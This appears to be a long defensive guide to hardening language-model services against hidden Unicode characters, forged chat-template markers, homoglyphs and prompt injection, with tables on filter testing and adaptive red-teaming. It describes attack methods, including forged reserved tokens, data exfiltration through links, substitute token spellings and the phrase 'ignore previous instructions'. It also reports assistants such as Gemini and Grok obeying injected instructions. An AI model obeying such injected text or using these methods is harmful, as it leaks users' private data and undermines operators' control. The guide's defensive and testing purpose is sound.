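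As in AI search, a service with tools has to clean every tool result as well as the user's message. It should also clean the model's output, because language models can write tag characters as well as read them. An injected instruction could make a model hide private information in a link. The link would look normal, but clicking it would send the information to the attacker. Rehberger notes that many applications now remove tag characters before and after the model runs.

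### Providers' reasons for filtering or not filtering

In 2025, FireTail told Google about the problem of invisible instructions. Google declined to fix it, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (October 2025). BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, which was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", that is, tricking a person into doing something harmful.

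This reasoning is weak in the calendar case. People can defend themselves against social engineering by looking carefully at a message, but here the text is hidden and they see only Gemini's summary, which they have reason to trust more than a stranger's invitation.

Google excluded jailbreaks, which make a model break its own rules, from its rewards for reporting security faults. Its reason, given in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, was that they typically affect only the user's own session. That makes sense when users deliberately trick their own chatbot, but not when someone else sends them the instruction.

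Rehberger says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't intend to filter tag characters either, and concludes that developers who build on its Claude models have to do it themselves. He doesn't give the company's reasons. There is a reasonable case for leaving the filtering to developers, since they know which languages their users write in and which hidden characters those users need. A tool that inspects files for hidden characters would also stop working if the provider removed those characters first.

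Test results for Claude appear to conflict. BGR reports that in FireTail's tests, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot resisted invisible instructions, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. But Rehberger found that Amazon Q, a programming assistant built on Claude, followed them. The tests may have used different models or wording, or the chat product may have cleaned the text before it reached the model. Developers should therefore test the finished application rather than rely on results for the provider's own chatbot.

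Several developers have added the filter themselves. Rehberger lists Amazon Q among them, and Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph did the same for its programming assistant, Amp.

### Text that imitates the service's markers

A service built on a chat model puts markers between the parts of a conversation to show the model where the operator's instructions end and a user's message or a web page begins. Each marker is a short string of characters with its own entry in the tokeniser's dictionary, so the model receives it as a single reserved unit.

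A stranger can type the characters of a reserved marker into a web page. If the tokeniser converts them into the reserved token, the model receives a genuine marker, and the text after it appears to come from the operator. In a study by Chang and colleagues, forged markers raised the success rate of injected instructions from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI assistants that use tools.

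The operator controls the tokeniser, however, and can encode untrusted text using only ordinary dictionary entries. The forged marker then reaches the model as several ordinary pieces. The characters stay the same, so a page that mentions a marker for an innocent reason loses nothing.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on four open models. In each of 400 cases, a model read tool output that contained an instruction to use a harmful tool. The attack counted as a success if the model tried to use the harmful tool.

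| Model | Forged markers, no defence | Forged markers, split into ordinary pieces | Same instruction without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Splitting a marker also makes the text longer, and the added length alone might have weakened the attack. To check this, the researchers left the markers whole and added the same number of units elsewhere in the text. In the tests shown here, the success rate changed by less than two percentage points.

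On three of the models, the defence blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Llama, though, an attacker could leave out the markers and still succeed about half the time. The defence stops forged markers from strengthening an instruction, but it does not remove the instruction.

Qwen3-8B was different because it could recognise the forged conversation from its text, largely through the reasoning it writes before it acts. Turning this reasoning off cut the attack's success rate against the defended model from 75.3% to 35.8%.

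The effect was smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks, where an attack counts as successful only if the assistant completes the harmful action. In these tasks, keeping the reserved markers raised the attack's success rate by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B.

### What the marker defence costs

The defence showed almost no side effects in tests. Zhan and colleagues ran it on 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, covering banking, travel and workplace messages, and it changed none of the units the models would receive. They also gave assistants 57 normal tasks, of which the assistants completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it. The difference could easily be chance, and the test was too small to rule out a modest loss in quality.

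The standard setting for this defence, from the software company Hugging Face, may protect operators less than they expect because it splits only the markers that a model's configuration labels as special. The researchers examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face's website, which together used 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these, the setting missed markers connected with tools, including some that show where a tool's output begins and ends. An attacker whose text arrives in a tool's output can forge those markers.

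A programmer can stop forged markers from becoming reserved units by calling the inner part of the tokeniser directly, but this can also remove spaces, some accents and all emoji. The method that worked in the study kept every step of the tokeniser except the search for reserved markers. The service applied this method only to untrusted text and encoded its own instructions separately.

The order of the cleaning steps matters too. NFKC replaces full-width letters, brackets and other symbols with ordinary ones, so it could turn an imitation of a marker into the real string. Removing a zero-width space from the middle of a marker has the same effect. The service should finish all cleaning first, then encode the result without reserved units.

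### Ordinary words that work like markers

Once the reserved markers stop working, an attacker can look for a substitute. Zhan and colleagues tried between 115 and 133 spellings on each model. They chose the most successful on one set of cases and tested it on another. For comparison, they used six simple misspellings chosen in advance.

| Model | No defence | Defence, best simple misspelling | Defence, best spelling found |
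|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The search recovered most of the success that the defence had removed. On Llama, the defence cut the attacker's best success rate by 45 percentage points when only simple misspellings were available, but by less than six points after the search.

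A homoglyph filter wouldn't have prevented this. On three of the four models, the best substitute was an ordinary dictionary entry that looked nothing like the marker but had similar learned values. The model computes with those values, so it can respond to the two in a similar way. On Llama, spellings that resembled the marker, including ones with homoglyphs or zero-width characters, succeeded only 50% to 59% of the time in the first set of cases.

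In another experiment, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced only the marker's learned values with those of the nearest ordinary entry. On Llama, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, as often as with the real marker. The same replacement did not restore the full attack on Qwen3-8B.

An operator could block the substitutes, but they are ordinary text that honest users also write, and they differ between models. The study covered open models that an operator runs on its own computers. A company that sells access to a model can keep the model's learned values private, which should make this kind of search harder.

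The defence is still worth having because it is cheap and stops the simplest version of the attack.

### Plain instructions in Google Translate

In early 2026, a Tumblr user called Argumate found that Google Translate sometimes answered questions instead of only translating them. The input was a question in Chinese, followed on a new line by a request in English to answer it in the translation. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the experiment worked again on 7 February. The translator answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and answered that it was a large language model trained by Google when asked what it was.

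The fault appeared in translations from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. The request had to be in English and on its own line, and rewording it usually stopped it from working. One question got an answer only about half the time. Several readers of the post couldn't reproduce the result by 10 February or on a phone, although others still could on a desktop computer. Google may have been serving different models to different people.

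The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* blames the fault on the move to Gemini and reports that another user got the translator to produce answers that were not harmless. Android Authority suggested switching to Translate's "Classic" mode when it covered the fault, and Google had not commented at that time.

People who type such a request into their own translator mostly affect themselves. A greater danger would be a web page with an instruction that changed its translation for every visitor. The LessWrong post didn't test web pages, documents or Google's programming interface, so it isn't clear whether such an attack would have worked.

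None of the cleaning steps described so far would have changed the input. Every character was ordinary, and people often translate text that mixes two languages. The request was also something a person might want to translate. If a teacher pastes in an exam paper that says "answer the question in brackets", the correct output is the same sentence in another language. A filter that deleted instructions would damage the exam paper, as well as recipes, manuals and many emails.

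### Instructions that reach AI search

The search chatbots tested in 2023 changed their sources and answers when a query contained hidden characters. Those tests didn't try to give the chatbots instructions, but later attacks did. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three faults in Google's Gemini products, including one in a model that used people's search history to personalise answers. An attacker could plant instructions in a victim's search history, and Gemini would read them the next time it used that history.

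The instructions could make Gemini produce a link that sent the user's saved information or location to the attacker. Tenable (2025) reported the fault to Google on 4 April 2025, and Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model. Google therefore does treat some prompt injection as a security fault. It may have acted here because the attack exposed private data, although a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation could also do that.

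Google had already restricted the use of images and links to send data out of Gemini, but this left web browsing as another route. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* shows that an instruction could still make Gemini visit an address that contained the user's saved information.

Other assistants have similar problems. The news article *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* describes Grok following disguised instructions in material it was asked to summarise.

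A web page can also mislead an assistant without giving it an instruction. In December 2025, the security company LayerX made a page whose stored text looked like video-game fan fiction. In a browser, it urged readers to take steps that would give an attacker control of their computer. LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, whether the page was safe, and all of them missed the danger. They read the stored text, while the user saw the page as the browser displayed it. Cleaning the characters wouldn't have helped because the difference came from the page's design.

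### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once encouraged people to think of prompt injection as a successor to SQL injection, a warning covered in ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads programmers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

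A parameterised query works because the database fixes the command before it handles the data. A language model has no such step. It repeatedly predicts the next unit of text from all the text so far, so both the operator's instruction and a sentence in a job applicant's CV can influence the prediction. David C gives the example of a recruitment system in which a model scores a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instruction, but this only makes the wrong response less likely.

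David C advises against relying on a list of forbidden phrases. A filter can block "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can word the same instruction in many other ways.

Zhan and colleagues found that models learn to treat reserved markers as boundaries, and that training them to follow instructions strengthened this in all three pairs of models tested. The models therefore distinguish, to some extent, between different parts of the text. But they learned this distinction from examples and nothing enforces it, which is why an ordinary word with similar learned values could take a marker's place.

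David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the operator has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm they can do.

### Separating data or limiting the model's powers

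Some researchers still hope to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model. Zhan and colleagues list several designs. One uses each token's learned values to mark it as instruction or data, and another gives trusted and untrusted text separate sets of tokens. The second is the closest to a parameterised query, because an outsider couldn't write a trusted token.

The model would still have to learn not to obey commands in untrusted units, even though it must understand those units to translate or summarise them. The main disagreement is over whether training can make this reliable. Zhan and colleagues suggest using their method to examine models trained to resist injection, but they haven't done so. They also note that defences often fail once attackers adapt to them.

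Other designs put the boundary outside the model. David C describes work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major studies of this approach. Their system prevents untrusted data from changing the program's control flow, the sequence of steps it carries out. A stranger's text can supply a value, such as a date or a name, but can't add a step. This works best for tasks the system can plan in advance. An assistant that has to read an email to determine its next step is harder to protect.

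A simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more powers than that person. A stranger who sends an email can't look through the recipient's files, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either.

The table applies this rule to the four services from earlier, assuming that each now runs on a general language model.

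| Service | What the model should not be able to do | What an injected instruction could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Use tools or see other users' text | The translation |
| Moderation filter | Do anything except return a score | The score |
| AI search | See saved personal data while reading web pages, or send data to other websites | The answer |
| Bank's chatbot | Make a payment without the customer's approval | The account number it suggests |

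The last column shows where limiting a model's powers stops helping. A translator with no tools can't leak anyone's files, but it can still produce a false translation. A moderation model may return a low score because a comment contains an instruction to do so. The operator needs a separate check on the output in both cases. For moderation, that check could be an older kind of classifier, which can mislabel altered text but can't follow instructions.

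The rule also makes assistants less useful. A customer may want the bank's chatbot to pay an invoice, but the invoice comes from a stranger. The bank can let the model read the invoice and fill in a payment form without giving it the power to send money. Ordinary software can then check the account number and show it to the customer for approval.

According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, the Gemini apps try to detect injected instructions. Detection can reduce the number of successful attacks, but David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a service, a language model may not be suitable for it.

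## Testing the filter and monitoring it in use

A filter can miss altered text or damage legitimate text, and a change that reduces one error often increases the other. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives an extreme example from a detector of AI-written text. At its default setting, the detector caught 98.5% of machine-written texts but labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. A stricter setting removed these false positives, but the detector caught only 1.2% of the machine-written texts.

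An operator therefore needs two test sets, one of altered texts and one of ordinary texts, and should report the results for both together.

### Altered texts

The altered set should start from sentences like those the service receives. For each sentence, a program makes versions with invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions, using perturbation budgets of one, three and five. It also makes one heavily altered version of each kind, for example with 250 invisible characters. For 300 sentences, this gives 4,800 altered texts in each language.

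The 2021 experiments by Boucher and colleagues used only three invisible characters, while *Fall of Giants* listed 24. The operator can test every Unicode code point instead. There are about 1.1 million, few enough for a program to put each one in the middle of an ordinary word, run the result through the filter and check that only permitted characters come out. Rules that depend on neighbouring characters, such as those for joiners and emoji, need more varied tests.

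The set should also include combinations of encodings. Graves points out that an attacker who doesn't know which provider's model a service uses could encode an instruction in both tag characters and zero-width characters.

Other encodings can hide text too. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner for AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. The scanner caught homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but it missed instructions written in web codes or in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The study recommends decoding the text until nothing changes and scanning it at every level, to catch instructions encoded more than once. A service should do this only on a copy, and should still decode the working text just once.

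Several free tools can produce the altered texts. The website *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken* has a generator and a detector that run in a browser, which is enough for trying a few sentences. The tool garak is better suited to larger tests. By default, it makes one change to each prompt, in English, and measures whether the change stops a language model from refusing a harmful request. Someone testing a translator would have to allow more changes per text, supply ordinary sentences and add a way to compare the translations.

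### Ordinary texts

The ordinary set needs honest text in every supported language, especially text that the filter's rules could damage. It should include:

- Persian words with non-joiners, and Sinhala words with joiners
- Hebrew and Arabic sentences that contain English names and directional isolates
- Thai text with zero-width spaces
- Russian words made entirely of letters that look Latin
- emoji sequences, superscripts, fractions and unusual surnames
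- text that people have copied from web pages and PDFs.

Test results in English may not hold for other languages. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) calculated how much information a hidden watermark could carry in different languages. In most, invisible characters could carry about 2.30 bits per character of text, or roughly five choices at each position. In Arabic and in scripts that merge consonants into joint forms, the figure was 1.57 bits, or about three choices, because the watermark had to leave out the two joiners. The capacity of homoglyphs varied much more, from under one bit in some languages to 4.78 bits in English. A test in English therefore gives the attacker far more look-alikes to choose from than the same test in some other languages.

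The test set should also include users' innocent mistakes. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small model that screens requests in Russian and English. The model wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary requests, but 26.2% of those in a category called "wrong_layout", which probably means text typed with the keyboard set to another language, a common mistake.

Operators should measure a filter's accuracy on short messages separately. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, one detector flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a setting that should have flagged about 1% of human texts overall. The same study found that 336 of 1,008 texts labelled as human in an existing test collection were machine-written, so an operator who borrows a collection should check a sample of it by hand.

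### What to measure

The operator should send each text through the service in four ways and compare the outputs with the normal one.

| Text | Filter | What the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | The normal result |
| Ordinary | On | Damage that the filter causes |
| Altered | Off | Whether the attack works at all |
| Altered | On | Damage that the filter fails to prevent |

If the model can give different answers to the same text, the operator should run the ordinary text several times to find out how much the answers normally vary.

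For translation, BLEU or edit distance can measure the difference, but a person should also check names, numbers and negatives, because a wrong digit in an account number barely changes either score. For moderation, the test should count changed decisions as well as changed scores. A search engine can use the hiding, surfacing and disruption scores.

The operator can also test the filter without running the model, which takes less compute. The operator cleans both the altered text and the original, then checks whether the results are identical. An exact comparison can reveal gaps in the filter that are easy to miss with a similarity score. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, texts with homoglyphs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.988 out of 1 after cleaning, but only 31% matched exactly. The attack could replace a capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, and the replacement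 table contained only the Greek one.

The number of suspicious characters a filter removes is a poor measure of how well it works. In the same study, the full Unicode look-alike table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs removed 61.8%. The full table still gave worse results, because it caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more unaltered human text. The small table didn't do this for any detector.

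The program that compares outputs can also hide damage. If it applies NFKC to both texts first, it will treat 10⁵ and 105 as the same. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing transcriptions, discusses how normalisation and look-alike characters affect such comparisons and advises evaluators to decide how a model should handle look-alikes.

Each cleaning step also needs its own test. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, homoglyph attacks succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC normalisation, and 2% of the time after the researchers mapped look-alike characters to Latin letters. Testing only the whole filter wouldn't have shown that NFKC didn't reduce this attack's success rate.

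The operator should measure the delay the filter adds, both at the median and for the slowest 1% of requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses a language model to judge requests, and reports a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds in one setup and 32.75 in another with the same model. A character filter does much less work and should be faster, but only a test on the operator's own computers will show the actual delay.

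### How many texts are enough

Suppose a filter stops all 300 altered texts in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A filter with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of almost 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same figure.

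| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

If the 300 texts include 75 of each kind of change, the limit for each kind is 3.9%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the texts are a random sample of those the filter will process, and that the tester notices every failure. Ten altered versions of one sentence don't count as ten independent trials. An attacker's texts aren't a random sample, because the attacker sends whatever is most likely to get through. Even at a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

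A similar calculation applies to false rejections. If a filter wrongly rejects 0.1% of legitimate texts in testing, a service that receives a million legitimate texts a day would reject about 1,000 of them. This assumes one decision per text and a test set that resembles real traffic.

The rate of wrong rejections for one language can be much higher than the average. If 20,000 of the million texts are in Persian and all 1,000 wrong rejections are among them, the service wrongly rejects 5% of its Persian texts. To show that the rate for a language is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 ordinary texts in that language with no rejections.

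False alarms can also outnumber real alerts. If the same service receives 100 attacks a day and catches them all, its staff get about 1,100 alerts, of which 9% are real.

Recent measurements of false rejections mostly cover guard models, which look for harmful requests or injected instructions rather than hidden characters. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while two other guards rejected one and three. The 95% ranges for those two overlap (roughly 0.01% to 0.3% and 0.06% to 0.5%), so the test can't show which rejects fewer harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-rejection rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. The studies used different prompts, so an operator can't use any of these rates to predict the rate on another service. But for a service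 that receives a million honest texts a day, the difference between 0.1% and 2.2% is 21,000 false rejections daily.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A fixed test set overstates safety because real attackers see what fails and try something else. Developers can also tune a filter, even unintentionally, to the specific texts in the set.

The best evidence comes from defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had done well against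 fixed attacks.

These rates don't apply to a character filter. Recognising a malicious instruction is much harder than removing a zero-width space, and a filter that permits only a short list of characters leaves an attacker few inputs to try. Adaptive testing is most needed for the parts that involve judgement, such as homoglyph mapping, OCR and guard models.

An operator can run an adaptive test as follows:

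1. Make a private copy of the whole service, including the filter, and tell the testers how the filter works.
2. Set aside half of the test sentences.
3. Run a search program, such as the differential evolution from the 2021 experiments, on the remaining sentences. Score each altered text by the service's output after cleaning, so that the search looks for changes the filter misses.
4. Have people try to beat the filter as well, and check the successful attacks by hand in case they only exploited a fault in the scoring.
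5. Try the successful methods on the sentences set aside in step 2.
6. Repair the filter, add the attacks to the fixed set and repeat the test with new sentences.

Testing an attack on the sentences set aside shows whether it works beyond the cases used to develop it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in January 2025, used this method on an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks developed on some tasks and tested on others reached 81%.

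CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% figure suggests that some attacks failed nearly every time, so the average is a poor guide to any particular attack. The operator should report the success rate of each attack separately, especially where a single success could do serious harm.

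If an automated search finds no attacks that get past the filter, the search itself may be poor. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, ran an attack program that received no useful signal about which attempts were better, so the researchers did not count its failure as evidence that the defence worked. An operator can check for this problem by first running the search with the filter off. If it still finds nothing, the fault is in the search. Graded scores also help, because a result of "blocked" every time doesn't show whether the attempts are getting closer to success.

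A long run of tests without a failure can still be misleading. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an attack program that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. A defence that checked the model's output with ordinary software let no secrets leak in 15,000 attacks. By the table above, the plausible failure rate would be below 0.02%, but the table assumes independent trials, and attacks that learn from one another aren't independent. The result also applies to secrets that the operator knows in advance, whereas a translation service has no such list of wrong outputs to check for.

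A filter has to stop both fixed and adaptive attacks, so adaptive tests don't replace the fixed set. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injected instructions in response to a defence. Against a defence called DRIFT, it raised the attack success rate from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against some weak defences, however, it did worse than the fixed attacks, partly because its rules required every new attack to differ from the old ones.

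### Limits on slow inputs

A limit on stored characters gives some protection against sponge examples, but it doesn't limit the model's work closely enough. A limit of 1,000 characters would accept 50 letters and 950 zero-width spaces. If those spaces reach a tokeniser with byte fallback, each becomes three units, so the model receives at least 2,850 units for a message that looks one line long.

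The service should therefore apply several limits:

- stored characters, before cleaning begins
- characters after normalisation, which can make a text longer
- units that the tokeniser produces
- units that the model may write in reply
- processing time for each request, and total processing time for each customer.

Operators should base the filter's limits on ordinary traffic in each language, because a tokeniser may split a sentence into several times as many tokens in one language as in another. When cleaning exceeds its time limit, the service should reject the text or hold it for review. If the service passes the uncleaned text to the model instead, an attacker can bypass the filter by sending text that takes too long to clean.

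A customer who sends hundreds of versions of one text may be searching for an attack. The versions have different stored characters, but most become identical after cleaning. The service can compute a fingerprint of each cleaned text and raise an alert when many different texts from one customer share a fingerprint. Sarabamoun's *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* suggests rate-limiting and logging requests to encode or decode text.

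### Alerts and samples

The service should count unusual characters by category, language and route of entry. Useful categories include directional overrides, deletion controls, tag characters outside flags, long runs of zero-width characters, words that mix alphabets, and characters that the service's version of Unicode doesn't define. A sudden rise matters more than the total, because a number of joiners that is normal in Persian would be suspicious in English.

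If a model can run programs, the operator should also monitor what those programs do. Graves suggests flagging code that converts characters to their numeric codes or binary digits to letters, because the model may be using it to decode a hidden instruction.

Alerts cover only the problems that someone anticipated, so staff should also review a random sample of accepted and rejected texts. The rejected texts show which legitimate users the filter is blocking, and the accepted ones may reveal attacks it missed. However, a sample of 300 accepted texts will probably contain no attacks if fewer than one in a thousand is an attack. It makes sense to take extra samples from texts that cleaning changed and texts with unusually slow or repetitive outputs.

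OCR is useful for monitoring the filter even if it is too slow or inaccurate to run on every request. Each day, the service can render a few thousand stored texts as images, read the images with OCR and compare the results with the cleaned versions. A person can then review the differences, which will include OCR mistakes as well as faults in the filter.

### When to test again

A filter that passed its tests can fail after a change elsewhere in the service.

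| Change | What can go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New tokeniser | It treats invisible characters or reserved markers differently | The altered set, with the filter on and off |
| New model | It responds differently to characters that the policy permits | Both sets, followed by an adaptive search |
| New font | Different characters look alike, or OCR makes new mistakes | Homoglyphs and drawn text |
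| New Unicode version | New characters get through, or stored skeletons no longer match | Every code point, then both sets |

An outside provider may update its model without telling the operator, so the operator should run a small set of altered and ordinary texts through the live service every day, using every route available to users. The operator should also clear cached results after any repair. Schwarz warns that cached content can return to a system without being checked again.

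### Signs of common failures

Many faults leave recognisable traces in outputs, logs or complaints:

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The model responds to abuse that the moderation check scored as harmless | The service cleans text for the model but not for the moderation check |
| An altered text fails in the web form but works as a file | One route bypasses the filter |
| Rejections rise in one language after an update | A new rule blocks joiners or directional controls that the language needs |
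| Account numbers come out reversed | The filter deletes directional controls without resolving them |
| "rnoney" appears in a translation | The model is receiving skeletons |
| 10² becomes 102 | A component applies NFKC to text that the user will see |
| Search finds new altered pages but not old ones | Nobody rebuilt the index |
| All alerts stop after an update | The monitor now reads cleaned text, which has nothing left to detect |

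Operators can detect that a moderation check is reading uncleaned text without waiting for complaints. Each component logs a fingerprint of the text it receives, and a program compares the fingerprints for each request. If the model's fingerprint differs from the moderation check's, they received different texts. Components that convert the text further should log the fingerprint first. Otherwise, a routine conversion, such as changing a superscript to an ordinary character, will trigger a false alert.

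## Who has to fix the fault, and how providers responded

In 2021, before publishing *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues warned four suppliers of large language systems and proposed defences ranging from fixed input-cleaning rules to OCR. In his thesis, submitted in December 2023, Boucher reports that the suppliers had made "virtually no changes" more than two years after the warning. The one exception was Google, whose translator appeared to resist homoglyphs and invisible characters but not directional controls. An attacker could therefore still try to make the translation show account 4321 where a reader of the original sees 1234.

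According to a post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, only Google had acted by the time of the talk the post describes, but the researchers had since heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. The post dates from 2022, since it refers to the 2021 disclosures as last year's. Boucher's later account doesn't mention a Microsoft fix. Microsoft may not have finished it by then, or the researchers may not have noticed its effects.

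Neither account describes a systematic retest, and both are now old. Google has since begun using Gemini for translation, which could have fixed the remaining weakness or reintroduced the others.

### Trojan Source, the same trick in program code

In June 2021, the researchers realised that attackers could also use directional controls to deceive people who review software. They called the attack Trojan Source. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, ignores comments and accepts almost any text between quotation marks, so an attacker can put directional controls in either place without causing an error. The controls change how the surrounding code appears on screen, and the reviewer approves code that differs from the stored text the compiler uses, as in the earlier example of Alice's bank balance.

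The attack worked in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and SQL. Many open-source projects accept code from strangers and rely on human review to keep out anything malicious. Ross Anderson, Boucher's supervisor and co-author, said that the attack was, as far as he knew, "the first one to affect almost everything" (Krebs on Security, 2021).

Another version of the attack uses homoglyphs. Boucher defined two functions whose names both looked like sayHello, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н (U+041D). Most compilers treated them as separate functions without a warning. An attacker could use this to replace a trusted function that handles passwords with a copy that leaks each password before processing it.

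### Ninety-nine days from warning to publication

The researchers used coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a fault tells the affected suppliers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing.

| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 July to 4 August | The researchers send a two-page summary to 13 companies and open-source organisations |
| 9 September | The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps with such disclosures, takes on the case and later brings the total to 19 |
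| 18 October | MITRE issues two CVE numbers, which are public reference numbers for vulnerabilities, and the researchers alert the maintainers of Linux systems |
| 1 November | The researchers publish the attack, and many suppliers release repairs at the same time |

Getting a report to the right person was difficult. Five of the first 13 suppliers to receive a report used outside companies to sort incoming reports. These companies often replied within hours but closed many reports as harmless, because they worked from lists of familiar faults. Asking for one of the supplier's own employees to review the report usually solved the problem. Some suppliers that handled their own reports ignored the warning until the researchers contacted someone they already knew there.

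The CVE numbers brought more attention, even though MITRE doesn't appear to judge whether a report describes a real vulnerability before issuing one.

Bug bounties worked against coordinated disclosure. Nine of the 13 organisations ran bounties, which pay people who report faults, and five of them paid a total of $11,232. Companies typically don't pay for reports that arrive through the CERT Coordination Center, so a researcher who wants the money has a reason to tell the paying companies first and everyone else later. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) calls this conflict of incentives "potentially dangerous" and suggests changes to the disclosure system. Boucher recommends that bounties also cover reports sent through shared channels.

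### What the software companies repaired

The abstract of Boucher's thesis claims patches to "dozens" of products, while the chapter describes public changes to eleven:

- The code-hosting websites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket began to show directional controls or warn about them.
- The editors Visual Studio Code and Emacs began to highlight them, while Visual Studio and Sublime Text now ignore them when displaying code.
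- The Rust and GCC compilers began to warn about them by default, and the Julia language banned directional controls that a comment or piece of quoted text opens but doesn't close.
- The LLVM project added a check to a separate tool, which helps only programmers who run that tool.

Many of these repairs were partial. GitHub and Bitbucket, for example, added no defence against look-alike or invisible characters.

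Some suppliers refused. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug", arguing that the code deceives human reviewers and that the Java team doesn't supply review tools. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, objected that it has no separate compiling step, so a false alarm would appear only when the program was already running. They recommended scanning the code beforehand. Python's developers said they might address the attack in a later version, and the teams behind Go and C# made no commitment.

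Boucher accepts that compilers can't protect programmers from every mistake, but he thinks they should warn about well-known dangers, as many C compilers already do when a program uses the unsafe function `gets`. Language service providers must similarly choose between cleaning text in their own models and leaving it to each developer who builds on those models.

### Testing the explanations

Boucher's account includes no explanation from the four suppliers of language systems for their inaction. The researchers themselves suggest several possible reasons: the cost of retraining models, differences between programmers and data scientists, lower expectations of reliability, less press attention, the immaturity of the technology and its market, and confusion over who should act.

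Retraining a large model takes time and money, but most of the proposed repairs don't need it, because they clean the text before it reaches the model. Only the repairs that change how the model represents characters require a new model.

Google's partial repair also fits this explanation badly. If retraining were the main obstacle, Google would likely have dealt with directional controls early, since a program can handle them outside the model. Instead, it had dealt with homoglyphs, which are much harder to clean up by rule. Google may have hesitated over directional controls because Hebrew and Arabic writers need them, but it has not confirmed this.

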